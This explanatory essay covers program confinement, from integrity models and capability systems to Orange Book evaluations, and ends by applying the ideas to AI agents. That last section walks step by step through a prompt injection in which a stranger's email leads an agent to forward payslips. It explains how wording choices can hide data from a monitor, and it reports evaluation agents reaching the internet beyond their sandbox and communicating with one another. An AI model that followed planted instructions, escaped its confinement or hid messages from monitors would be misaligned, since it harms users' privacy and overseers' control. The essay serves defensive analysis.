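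Because certification is difficult, prone to error and must be repeated after every change to a program, Clark and Wilson tried to leave as much as possible to the enforcement rules, which are the same for every company. The model also limits how much code needs certification. Word processors, spreadsheets and report generators can contain any number of mistakes without damaging the accounts, because rule E1 prevents them from changing constrained items. This works well for a company with a few dozen standard transactions, but less well when people want a program to do something new each day.

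It also does not quite fit the borrowed tax program, whose author will not let anyone examine the code. The borrower could treat the return as unconstrained data and have a small certified procedure check it before filing. The procedure can easily check that the income matches the records and that the columns add up. But to check that the program has claimed the right deductions, it would have to redo the tax calculation that the borrower needed the program for.

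Clark and Wilson's paper immediately influenced people who worked on government security. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a three-day meeting held in response to the paper in October 1987. Four years later, Mayfield and colleagues found that Clark and Wilson's model was receiving more attention than any other, although it was not a formal mathematical model. They could not determine whether it or any of the competing models was complete.

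### LOMAC and Windows

Young writes in the lecture slides *Modeling Integrity* that only one of Biba's three policies, strict integrity, had much lasting influence. People now use "the Biba model" to mean strict integrity, but two well-known systems for ordinary computers are closer to the other policies.

LOMAC, which Timothy Fraser presented in 2001, adds the low-water mark to Linux. Fraser aimed to protect important system files from viruses, Trojan horses and remote attackers without the incompatibility and extra administration that had put people off mandatory access control. Users could load LOMAC into a standard Linux 2.2 kernel without site-specific configuration. It gives system files a high integrity level and data from the network a low one. A program that reads from the network drops to the low level, so an attacker who takes control of it through a malicious message cannot use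 it to alter system files.

The low-water mark suits this purpose because it lets programs read anything, and most programs that use the network never need to change system files. Programs that install updates do, so they need an exemption. Researchers have since put similar integrity labels on the inputs of AI agents.

The operating system FreeBSD has its own version of this policy. According to FreeBSD's *mac_lomac* (2012), a manual page that was still part of version 14.0, an administrator can start a program at a lower level and let it return to a higher one later. This is less strict than the original policy, under which a program that had dropped to a lower level could recover only by restarting, but it requires trusting the program to return only when that is safe.

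Microsoft introduced integrity levels in Windows Vista. Most programs run at a medium level, while Internet Explorer ran at a low one by default. If a malicious web page took control of the browser, it could not alter system files or most of the user's documents, because Windows does not let a process write to an object at a higher level. Windows also stops a process at a lower level from sending most kinds of messages to the windows of one at a higher level, much as Biba's third rule restricts calls between processes.

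By default, however, Windows places no such restriction on reading files, so its policy is closest to Biba's ring policy. A medium-level program can open a file that the browser has downloaded, and has to protect itself from whatever the file contains. The browser could read the user's documents, though not change them, and could send them over its network connection.

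## Can a program be confined by the authority it is given?

A system can stop a program from openly sending data to outsiders if the program starts with only the access its user gives it and the user can check this in advance. Two operating systems, KeyKOS and its successor EROS, offered such a check. The check does not close covert channels or prevent a program from misusing access that it needs for its job.

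The tax program in the earlier examples starts with all the borrower's permissions, and mandatory rules then limit what it can do with them. In a capability system, a process can instead use only the objects for which it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

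### Capabilities and access lists

A system can store the access matrix by column, as an access list for each file, or by row, as a list of capabilities for each process. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two are not equivalent, because the matrix does not show how programs refer to files or how its entries may change. Many people have regarded them as equivalent because both contain the same entries.

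With access lists, a program requests a file by name and the system checks whether the program's user may have it. The program does not specify which of its permissions it is relying on. Miller and colleagues call authority used this way ambient authority. In a capability system, the reference that names the file also grants permission to use it.

Access lists also have to name their subjects, which is awkward when processes start and stop all the time. In practice the lists name user accounts, so every program a person runs gets the same access. A capability system can give each process its own access. The borrower could give the tax program one capability to read the income records and another to write the return. The program could not try to open its author's notes file, because it would have no reference to that file.

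### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

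The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user wasn't allowed to change the billing file, but the compiler was, so the system let the compiler overwrite it and the company lost its billing information.

The compiler's programmers could not easily have prevented this. Users sometimes had good reasons to send output to other directories, including the system directory, and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever somebody added a file. Changing the system's rules did not help much. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

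Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler served two masters and could not tell the system which one it was acting for.

| Output | Who chooses the file | Whose authority the compiler means to use | What the system accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | the compiler's programmers | its own licence | either authority |
| Debugging | the user | the user's | either authority |

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the call did not cover permissions for things other than files.

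In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it a capability for the debugging file along with the request. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one. The compiler would write each output through the matching capability, without handling file names.

Programmers can do something similar on Unix, where an open file has a number, called a file descriptor, that one process can pass to another. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

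Capabilities let a program avoid this mistake but don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works can still use the wrong one. The compiler has to keep track of what each capability is for. The same kind of confusion can arise when an AI agent uses its user's permissions to follow a stranger's instructions.

### Confinement by construction

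Isolating programs is easy in a capability system. Designers divide all the objects into groups so that no capability in one group refers to anything in another. The groups then stay separate, because a process can pass a capability only to a process it can already reach. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice can introduce Bob to Carol only if she already has capabilities to both.

In *Security in KeyKOS* (1986), Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues wanted controlled sharing rather than isolation. KeyKOS had been running commercial applications since 1983. It used a factory, a trusted object that makes new copies of a program, to protect both the author's code and the data of whoever borrowed the program. Each copy arrives sealed, with its code already installed, and changing it requires the consent of both the copy's owner and the factory's owner.

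EROS calls its factories constructors. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains how they work. For the tax program, the steps are as follows.

1. The program's author asks the metaconstructor, a trusted part of the system, for an empty constructor.
2. The author installs the capabilities that every copy of the program should start with, including one for its code, and seals the constructor. After that, nobody can add more.
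3. The borrower finds the constructor in a directory and asks the metaconstructor whether it is genuine. The metaconstructor can recognise every constructor it has made.
4. The borrower asks the constructor whether a new copy would have any capability to the outside world apart from those the borrower supplies.
5. If the answer is no, the borrower supplies storage and processor time, and the constructor creates the copy.
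6. The borrower gives the new process a capability to read the income records.

If the answer in step 4 is yes, the borrower can refuse to use the program. The borrower can also specify in advance which exceptions are acceptable. The constructor checks only the capabilities it will hand out and never analyses the code, so the check takes the same short time regardless of the program's size. Lampson had hoped for a safeguard of this kind.

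The borrower does have to trust the system. In KeyKOS, the trusted code was about 50,000 lines, half of them in the kernel. An attacker could also defeat the EROS check by getting the borrower to use both a fake metaconstructor and a fake constructor. Shapiro thought this would be hard, since the system supplies the real metaconstructor with each account. For inexperienced users, he suggested letting only the program installer create constructors.

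Suppose every copy of the tax program starts with a capability to read a shared set of tax tables. In KeyKOS, an ordinary read-only capability would not be safe, because the tables might contain a second capability that allows writing. The program could fetch that second capability and use it to leak the income records. KeyKOS therefore introduced the sense key, which makes everything fetched through it read-only as well. *Advanced Operating Systems* (University of New South Wales, 2002) describes the EROS equivalent, "weak capabilities", through which a program can receive information but not send it.

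### Predicting where rights will spread

A constructor checks which access rights a program holds when it starts. That check is useful only if the borrower can predict which rights the program might acquire later, and no method can always predict this for access rights in general.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a protection system as an access matrix and a set of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might let a file's owner give another subject the right to read it. A matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it. Because owners can always give their rights away, an analyst should first remove from the matrix the subjects that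 are trusted not to do so.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide safety for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof, which Denning cited in favour of lattices, uses access rights to build a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each subject represents a cell and owns the subject representing the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state.

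Suppose the machine is in state q at the second cell, which contains X. Its instructions are to replace X with Y, switch to state p and move left. One command can make all these changes:

| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights over itself before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| Rights over itself after | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

When the machine moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No procedure can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

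Analysts can still prove that particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for deciding safety in systems whose commands each perform a single operation. Such a command cannot create a subject and give it rights in the same step, which simulating a Turing machine's tape requires. This restriction also rules out a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner. Limiting the number of objects makes safety decidable too, but deciding it probably takes exponential time.

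In the take-grant model, a process can create new objects and give itself rights over them, but the rules for passing rights on are fixed. If process x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has. If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has. Designers cannot add commands with their own conditions, so they cannot program a Turing machine in the model.

In a system made up entirely of cooperating processes, x can obtain a right held by z exactly when a chain of take and grant rights connects them. The direction of each right does not matter. If x can only grant rights to z, for example, x can still get a right from z in four steps:

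1. x creates a new process, v, with take and grant rights over it.
2. x gives z the right to grant to v.
3. z grants the wanted right to v.
4. x takes it from v.

An analyst can therefore answer the question by searching the existing chains. New processes do not change the answer, because each connects to the rest only through its creator.

In 2000 Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a formal verification of the EROS check, proving that in a class of capability systems that includes EROS, a program that passes the check at the start stays confined. Miller and colleagues report that the result holds for any capability system that controls data transfer and capability transfer independently. Shapiro and Weber's proof was about a model, so it applies to the real kernel only if the kernel behaves like the model. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* later addressed this gap for a different kernel, with a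 machine-checked proof that seL4's C code limits how authority can change.

### The dispute over the star-property

For years, many researchers believed that capability systems could not enforce confinement or the star-property, which forbids writing to a lower level. The belief goes back largely to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert. In Boebert's example, the system gives a process capabilities only to read at or below its own security level and to write at or above it. Suppose the tax program runs at the Secret level and its author's process at the Unclassified level.

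1. The author's process gets a capability to write to an Unclassified area of memory.
2. It stores a copy of that capability in the same area.
3. The tax program, which may read Unclassified data, reads the copy.
4. The tax program reads the income records and uses the copied capability to write them to the Unclassified area.

The system issued every capability correctly, but the Secret program ended up with one it should never have had. In *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems*, Kain and Landwehr (1987) found the same problem in any system that passes capabilities under the rules for copying data. They noted that published designs often lacked an explanation of how access rights spread, and they classified the possible designs.

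Miller and colleagues replied that most capability systems do not treat capabilities as data. In their version of Boebert's example, the system issues separate permissions for each:

| Access | Data | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| To memory at the process's own level | read, write | read, write |
| From Secret to Unclassified memory | read | nothing |
| From Unclassified to Secret memory | write | nothing |

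The attack now fails at step 3. The tax program can read the data in the Unclassified area but not the capability, so no capability can cross between levels.

Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. Frantz (2015), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter, who thought it was cheating to answer criticisms of capabilities by extending the capability model. That objection is weak in this case because KeyKOS, which was in commercial use before Boebert's paper appeared, already kept capabilities and data in separate kinds of storage to prevent forgery.

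As Miller and colleagues accept, Boebert's argument holds for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits that any program can copy. Their solution also depends on a trusted component, separate from the capabilities themselves, to track everyone's level and issue the right capabilities. In KeyKOS, trusted programs outside the kernel did this. The dispute was therefore partly about what counts as a capability system, but Miller and colleagues were right that designers could build one that enforced the star-property.

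### What limited authority leaves open

A tax program with no capability to the outside world can still vary how heavily it loads the processor. KeyKOS made some storage channels harder to use. Users draw storage from "space banks" and cannot see how much the whole system has left, so the disk-quota trick does not work between users with separate banks. Timing channels remain because the programs share a processor and its caches.

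A covert channel carries only bits. If the kernel keeps capabilities separate from data, the tax program could leak the borrower's income through the channel but could not send its author the capability to read the records. If capabilities are strings of bits, the program could send the capability too, and the author could then read the records directly.

The borrower can also withdraw access when the tax return is finished. To allow this, the borrower gives the tax program a capability to a small forwarding program instead of to the income records. The forwarder passes on the tax program's requests until the borrower switches it off, though this does not erase what the tax program has already read. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the supposed proofs against capabilities overlooked arrangements like this one because they considered only who held which permissions.

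Capabilities also do not stop a program from doing its job badly or dishonestly. Gligor's accounts-payable program could still print its extra cheque, because printing cheques is its job. If the tax program has to file returns online, a general capability to use the network would let it send the income records anywhere. The borrower could instead give it a capability that reaches only the tax office, but the program could still file a false return.

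## What happened when high-assurance systems were built?

A few companies built systems that passed the US government's most demanding security evaluations, but too few customers wanted them. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at class B2 or above by 1990. That same year, Digital Equipment cancelled another high-assurance system, the VAX security kernel. Several confinement methods still in use avoid the hardest problems by sharing fewer resources.

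### Classes B2 to A1

The Air Force first tried to pay for a secure system directly. Project Guardian was to rebuild Multics around a small security kernel, but some senior officers believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Air Force headquarters never fully funded the project, and it ended in 1976. The Defense Department then decided to publish criteria and evaluate ordinary commercial products that manufacturers submitted. In 1981 the department set up the National Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency, and the center published the criteria in 1983 as the Orange Book.

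The lower classes mostly list features. C1 and C2 require discretionary access control, and B1 adds labels and the star-property. From B2 up, the manufacturer must also produce increasingly strong evidence that the design enforces the policy.

| Class | Model | Specification and proof | Covert-channel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Formal model of the policy, proved consistent with its axioms | Accurate written description of the trusted computing base's interface | Search for storage channels and find their maximum rates |
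| B3 | As for B2 | Convincing argument that the description agrees with the model | Timing channels as well |
| A1 | As for B2 | Formal specification, shown to agree with the model by formal and informal methods | Formal methods required |

Even A1 does not require formal verification of the source code. Early drafts included a further class, A2, which did, and which also required a development team with security clearances. The published version reduced A2 to a speculative section on what might come after A1. The later proof for seL4 covers its source code.

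The center's staff informally called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They expected manufacturers to start there and move up as demand grew.

### Multics and SCOMP

Honeywell had already added labels to Multics for the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon. Programmers there with Secret clearances developed models for analysts who worked with Top Secret data. This was much easier than letting people with no clearance use computers that sometimes held classified missions, as the Military Airlift Command wanted to do. Karger and Schell write that the improvements to Multics made it suitable for a relatively benign environment. Multics received a B2 rating in 1985. A draft of the Orange Book had named the unfinished Guardian version as its example of B3.

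SCOMP, a minicomputer with its own security kernel, began as a part of Guardian meant to connect users' terminals to Multics. After Guardian ended, the Defense Department's research agency helped pay to develop SCOMP into a separate system similar to Unix, which received an A1 rating in 1984. Its successor, STOP-OS, was still on sale thirty years later. Lipner calls it the only survivor of the high-assurance systems that the Orange Book was meant to encourage.

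### The VAX security kernel

Digital aimed for an A1 rating on its VAX computers while letting customers keep their existing software. Its kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran a copy of VMS or ULTRIX, Digital's ordinary operating systems, and had its own secrecy and integrity labels. The kernel applied the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules to whole virtual machines and to the disks they used.

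Suppose the borrower runs the tax program under VMS in a virtual machine labeled (Secret, {payroll}), and the program's author uses an Unclassified virtual machine on the same computer. If the tax program tries to write to the author's disk, the kernel blocks the write, even if the program has taken control of VMS. VMS is therefore outside the trusted computing base for the mandatory rules, and evaluators don't have to examine it.

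This protection is coarse because, inside the Secret virtual machine, only the discretionary rules of VMS keep the income records from other users, and a Trojan horse can get around those rules. The two virtual machines also shared a processor, which left timing channels between them. The project produced fuzzy time as a way to slow these channels down.

The VAX had not been designed to run virtual machines. VMS used all four of the processor's privilege modes, but the kernel had to reserve the most powerful one. Digital changed the processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that control how it works, and ran two of VMS's modes in a single real mode. VMS still worked but lost the hardware protection between those two modes.

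Paul Karger and other members of the project reported in 1991 that they had done much of the development in virtual machines running on the kernel itself. This suggests that the kernel was fast enough for everyday work, at least for programmers with a strong interest in using it. Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko later drew lessons from the project on access control, layering, minimization and the verification of assurance in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012). In a layered kernel, each part depends only on the parts below it, so people can check the kernel one part at a time.

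Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990, and the kernel never became a commercial product. Lipner, who managed the work at Digital, says this was because the market was too small.

### Why so few people bought them

Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, including evaluations of new versions of products that had already passed. Only 15 of the 76 were at B2 or above.

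Evaluation was slow and often contentious. Experts who had worked together for years wrote the Orange Book, but other people applied it, and they disagreed with manufacturers about what terms such as "named objects" meant. Evaluators asked for design documents even at C2, where the book required little documentation. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers did not use. Evaluators even required one manufacturer to isolate the trusted software on a computer that did only administration and ran no untrusted programs.

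However, these complaints mostly concern C2 and B1, and manufacturers kept submitting products for those classes. A 1987 policy required government agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations rose from 5 in 1993 to 17 in 1994. Companies evidently tolerated the process when enough sales depended on it.

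Systems in the higher classes sold too few copies to justify their cost. Cryptosmith's 2005 *MLS Introduction* attributes the absence of multilevel security from commercial products to the combination of expensive development and a small number of users. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, the system whose covert channels Gligor measured, and then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to market it.

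Export rules may have made the market smaller still. They classed some automated theorem provers, the tools used for formal verification, as auxiliary military equipment. A company that sold computers worldwide had reason to avoid products that might need special permission to export. But these rules do not explain why the US government, the intended customer, bought so few.

A lack of applications is another possible explanation, since a new secure operating system usually has little software. The VAX kernel was designed to avoid this problem by running VMS and ULTRIX, but it could not make ordinary applications work across several security levels, which many users needed.

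For example, an officer reads a Secret email that contains one unclassified paragraph and wants to forward that paragraph to a colleague who has no clearance. The star-property forbids this because the mail program has read a Secret message. The officer can start again at the Unclassified level and retype the paragraph, or the designers can make the mail program a trusted subject. Research on military messaging at the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was hard to use securely and, in Lipner's words, "almost unusable" for email between levels.

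The burden of labels probably best explains the weak demand, because it applies even to military customers who took Trojan horses seriously. Informal reports suggest that labels were useful at the Pentagon, where people had a few well-defined jobs, but suited a network of people exchanging messages much less well. Lipner had proposed labels for commercial use in 1982, but he concludes that by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them.

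### Did evaluation make systems safer?

In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products. Lipner writes that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. This is a serious criticism of the programme as a whole, but it is weak evidence about A1 systems, because four in five evaluations were at B1 or below. There may never be good statistical evidence about the highest classes. Luke Muehlhauser asked Millen in an interview whether experiments had shown that formal methods find flaws that testing misses. Millen replied that so few people build security kernels that the results could not be statistically significant.

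The Orange Book scheme was open only to US companies, and other countries set up their own, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. The international Common Criteria replaced these schemes from 1999. At first, evaluators still demanded extensive design documents. The member countries eventually decided that this brought no benefit and moved to narrow lists of security features, with tests that each one works. In 2014, the US body that runs the scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

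Tests of this kind are cheaper but poorly suited to confinement because, as Anderson noted in 1972, testing cannot show that no flaws remain.

### SELinux and virtual machines

The National Security Agency developed SELinux, which brought mandatory access control to an ordinary operating system and has been part of Linux since 2003. Its main mechanism is a table, of the kind Boebert and Kain proposed in 1985, that specifies what each type of process may do with each type of file. The borrower could use it to let only the tax program read the income records, and to deny that program network access and any means of sending messages to other processes.

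Crowell and colleagues describe this use but do not think it is practical for ordinary people. Writing a reliable policy takes expert knowledge, SELinux does not address covert channels, and an attacker who takes over the Linux kernel can ignore the policy. Administrators use SELinux more to contain faults than to keep data secret. Android has enforced SELinux policies on all its processes since version 5.0, released in 2014, which Lipner overlooked when he judged in 2015 that few people used products with such controls. Phone owners never have to deal with the labels because Google and the manufacturers write the policies.

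Other systems also confine programs with virtual machines, as Digital did. Crowell and colleagues describe Storage Capsules, a research system that lets one virtual machine alternate between ordinary and sensitive work.

1. The borrower presses a special key sequence. The monitor saves a snapshot of the virtual machine and cuts off its network connection.
2. The monitor gives the machine access to the income records, which a separate, trusted virtual machine stores in encrypted form. The tax program calculates the return and saves it there.
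3. The borrower presses the keys again. The monitor removes access to the records, restores the snapshot and reconnects the network.

Restoring the snapshot erases anything the tax program left behind, so it enforces Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless. This works even if the program has taken over the operating system, provided the monitor is sound and no covert channel gets the data out. The borrower can't use the network while working on the return.

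### Separation kernels, diodes and guards

John Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981 to make one computer behave like several separate ones. The kernel divides the machine into partitions and lets them communicate only along routes the designer specified. It can enforce this without using security levels. If the tax program's partition has no route to its author's partition, the kernel does not have to check whether a message between them is allowed. Fixed shares of memory and processor time can remove many storage channels, but timing channels may remain.

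This approach is better suited to equipment that does the same job for years than to a computer on which people keep installing programs. Kernels small enough to support it are in wide use. In a review of twenty years of L4 kernels, Heiser and Elphinstone report that companies have deployed commercial versions on a large scale, including in safety-critical systems. The L4 family includes seL4, which can serve as a separation kernel.

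A data diode removes more of the sharing. It connects two networks through a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot travel back. An Unclassified office can send reports to a Secret headquarters, and no Trojan horse at headquarters can reply through the link. Unlike the NRL Pump, the diode also gives the office no acknowledgements, so the office has to send each report several times or add enough redundant data for the receiver to repair errors.

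Diodes can also protect integrity. If a power station sends its instrument readings out through one, engineers elsewhere can see them but cannot send commands back through the link. In both cases the protection lasts only until someone connects the two networks another way, for instance with a memory stick.

A diode does not help when a result has to leave the protected side. If the tax program runs on the Secret network, the tax return can't come back through the diode that brought the income records in. Organisations use a cross-domain guard for this, which is a trusted computer between two networks that releases only messages that satisfy its rules. The guard may require fixed fields with values in a certain range, search for forbidden words, or hold a message until a person approves it.

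A guard therefore checks an exchange that a diode would prevent. It does the same job as a trusted subject in the Bell–LaPadula model, but on a separate machine that does little else and is easier to examine. It can't detect whether a program chose a permitted value to send a hidden message. Suppose the guard releases one message an hour, always on the hour, with one of four standard values. The tax program can still leak two bits an hour, enough to send the sixteen-bit income figure in eight hours. If the guard let through free text, the program could leak far more.

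## What changes when the confined program is an AI agent?

An AI agent is harder to confine than the borrowed tax program, mainly because a stranger can make it leak data by planting instructions in something it reads. It also normally outputs free text, which can hide a lot of data. Lampson's rules still apply, but enforcing them strictly would prevent the agent from doing most of what people want it to do. Certifying the agent beforehand would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to certify behaviour that a program has learnt.

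Suppose the borrower now asks an AI agent to prepare the tax return. The payslips are in the borrower's mailbox. The agent can search the mailbox, send messages and browse the web, where it looks up this year's tax rates.

### Who is the adversary?

The borrower is still the customer, and the agent is the service. Lampson's third party, the owner, supplied the service and received whatever it leaked. The nearest equivalent to the owner is the company that developed the agent. Many agents run on such a company's servers, so the company receives the payslips as soon as the agent reads them. Confinement in Lampson's sense has then failed, and the borrower relies on the company's promises about how it handles the data. Running a model on the borrower's own computer would avoid this.

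A borrower who trusts the company still has other adversaries to consider.

| Adversary | How the agent comes to do harm | What the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page or email | The agent follows instructions in the text | A way to get text in front of the agent |
| The agent itself | It pursues its task, or something else it learnt to pursue, by means the borrower did not allow | No outside help |
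| Another agent | The two agents exchange information, openly or in code | A channel between them |

In the first case, the owner's two roles belong to different parties. The company wrote the service honestly, and the web page's author receives the leak.

If the agent itself is the adversary, there may be no owner. The agent might send the payslips to an online calculator because this helps it finish the tax return. It might also cause harm without leaking anything, such as by deleting messages, so the borrower has to confine the agent and also keep it to what it was authorized to do.

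The other agent might belong to the borrower's accountant. The two agents have good reason to exchange some information, so the system can't forbid all communication between them. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* considers the case where both the service and its owner are learnt agents, which may develop shared conventions that no programmer wrote down.

### A Trojan horse that arrives in the mail

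Prompt injection covers the first of these cases. It could happen as follows.

1. The borrower asks the agent to find the payslips and work out the tax.
2. The agent searches the mailbox. One of the results is a message from a stranger, which includes a request to forward all payslips to a certain address.
3. The language model receives the borrower's request and the stranger's message as parts of one long text. It treats both as instructions.
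4. The agent asks the mail service to forward the payslips. The borrower may send mail to anyone, so the service allows it.
5. The agent finishes the tax return, which is correct.

The attack works like a Trojan horse and passes every access check. But the borrower installed only the agent, and an inspector who examined it before step 1 would have found nothing malicious in it, so stricter control over what gets installed would not help. The malicious part arrived later, as data, and the next message could contain a different one. The stranger needs only the borrower's email address, not an account on the borrower's machine.

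Ordinary programs can also mistake data for commands. A badly written website may run part of what a visitor types into a form as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers can mark which text comes from the user and train the model to ignore instructions in other text, but this produces a learnt tendency that the machine does not enforce.

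Biba's strict integrity rule would prevent the attack by forbidding a trusted agent from reading a stranger's message, but this makes the rule useless to someone who wants an agent to read their mail.

### The agent as a confused deputy

The stranger has no right to read the payslips, but the agent does. Like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file, the agent uses one party's authority to carry out another's request.

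Hardy's remedy was for each request to come with the capability needed to carry it out. A stranger's message would come with no capability to read the mailbox, so the agent would have no authority to read it for the stranger. This worked for the compiler because its programmers knew which part of the program wrote which output and could keep the two capabilities apart. But an agent's next action depends on all the text it has received, and nothing in the model reliably records whose instruction led to the action.

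In a 2025 update on its work with US and British government testers, OpenAI described software flaws that, combined with the hijacking of an agent, could have let an attacker impersonate the agent's user on websites where the user had logged in. Because the attack needed both, it does not show what planted text could have achieved alone.

The borrower can limit the damage by giving the agent less authority. If the agent can read only messages from the employer and send only to the tax office, the stranger's message never reaches it, and it could not forward the payslips to the stranger even if it did. This works when the borrower knows in advance what the task requires, but it works less well for a general assistant, because the borrower cannot list every message it will have to read or every person it will have to answer.

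### Long-term memory

Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless is easy to apply to the language model itself. The numbers that determine a model's behaviour normally stay fixed while people use it, so the model retains nothing from one task to the next unless its developer later trains it on the conversations. An agent's memory usually consists of notes that the surrounding software stores and adds to the model's input in later tasks. The borrower can delete these notes or keep a separate set for each task.

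The difficulty is that people want the agent to remember things. If it remembers the accountant's address and last year's deductions, the borrower doesn't have to repeat them. But if the agent noted the borrower's salary while preparing the return, it might mention the salary months later in a letter to a landlord. Lampson's leak 0 can then happen without anyone planning it.

Memory can also preserve an attack. If the agent copies a stranger's instructions into its notes, it may follow them in a later task, after the borrower has deleted the original message. Lampson did not have to consider this, because the tax program's malicious instructions were already in its code.

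Denning and Denning's less strict rule would let the agent remember anything that does not depend on confidential data. This rule is hard to enforce for an agent, because the model may write a note about page layout after reading the payslips, and nobody can easily show that the note does not depend on them.

### Every tool and every service

Total isolation, which Lampson dismissed as impractical, has become practical for one purpose, training AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. The agents practise browsing on a stored collection of web material. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the system keeps some outside connections because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor its experiments. Isolation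 can go this far in training because nobody needs the agents to change anything in the outside world, whereas the borrower's agent has to file a real tax return.

The transitivity rule is less strict, but it requires every program a confined agent calls to be trusted or confined. The borrower cannot confine a search engine or a stranger's website, because they run on other people's computers. Even a request to read a page sends information out. If the agent searches for tax relief on a wheelchair, the search engine receives a strong hint about the borrower's health.

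The rule also covers programs that use the agent's output later. The agent might write a file, and another program running outside the boundary with more permissions might then open it and act on it. The SC Media commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* describes seven cases involving popular coding tools in which the intended boundary failed because restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside it. It concludes, much as Lampson's rule implies, that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output.

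OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents in its internal cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet through a service they had permission to contact. The transitivity rule is meant to prevent this failure, because confinement depended on the security of that service. Nobody had planted instructions to leave the test environment. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the evaluation tasks, so the agents were the adversary. They also communicated with one another, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated.

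The incident does not show how often an agent that customers use would do the same. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and an unreleased research prototype carried out most of the activity.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that many sandboxes are poorly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome of the incident. That may well be true, but OpenAI provided the service because some tasks needed it. A stricter sandbox would have had to omit the service or make it much more secure, which are the two choices the transitivity rule allows.

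### Free text

Masking, in which the caller determines what goes into a channel, worked for Lampson's bill because the customer could calculate the right amount. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* changes the example by making the billing program proprietary and too complicated for the customer to check. The customer can tell whether the bill is plausible but not whether it is exactly right, so the service can encode information in the difference between the billed amount and the correct one.

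An agent's output is nearly always like this. If the borrower could work out exactly what a message to the accountant should say, the borrower would not need the agent to write it. The borrower can still set some parts of the message, such as the recipient and the time of sending, but the agent chooses the wording.

The wording can carry a lot of information. Suppose the message has sixteen places where either of two phrases would do equally well, such as "Hello" or "Dear", and "I attach" or "I enclose". The agent can then write 2¹⁶ = 65,536 versions, enough to encode the borrower's income to the nearest dollar. Every version looks normal to a borrower who reads the message before approving it. Lampson suggested restricting the form of bills, but doing the same here would limit the agent to a set of standard letters, so it could no longer write whatever the occasion needs.

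A code of this kind works only if the receiver knows it. A stranger who plants instructions could include a code in them but would rarely need one, because an agent that can send mail freely can just attach the payslips. Codes become useful when a guard searches outgoing messages for confidential data. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* cites work showing that capable agents could then build channels practically undetectable to a monitor that only watches. The result depends on strong assumptions about what the agents share.

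### Channels through shared hardware

Masking the load on the machine is also harder with an agent, because the number of steps it takes depends on what it finds. The borrower cannot specify in advance how long the agent will take to search the mailbox, and making every task take as long as the slowest one would waste a lot of time.

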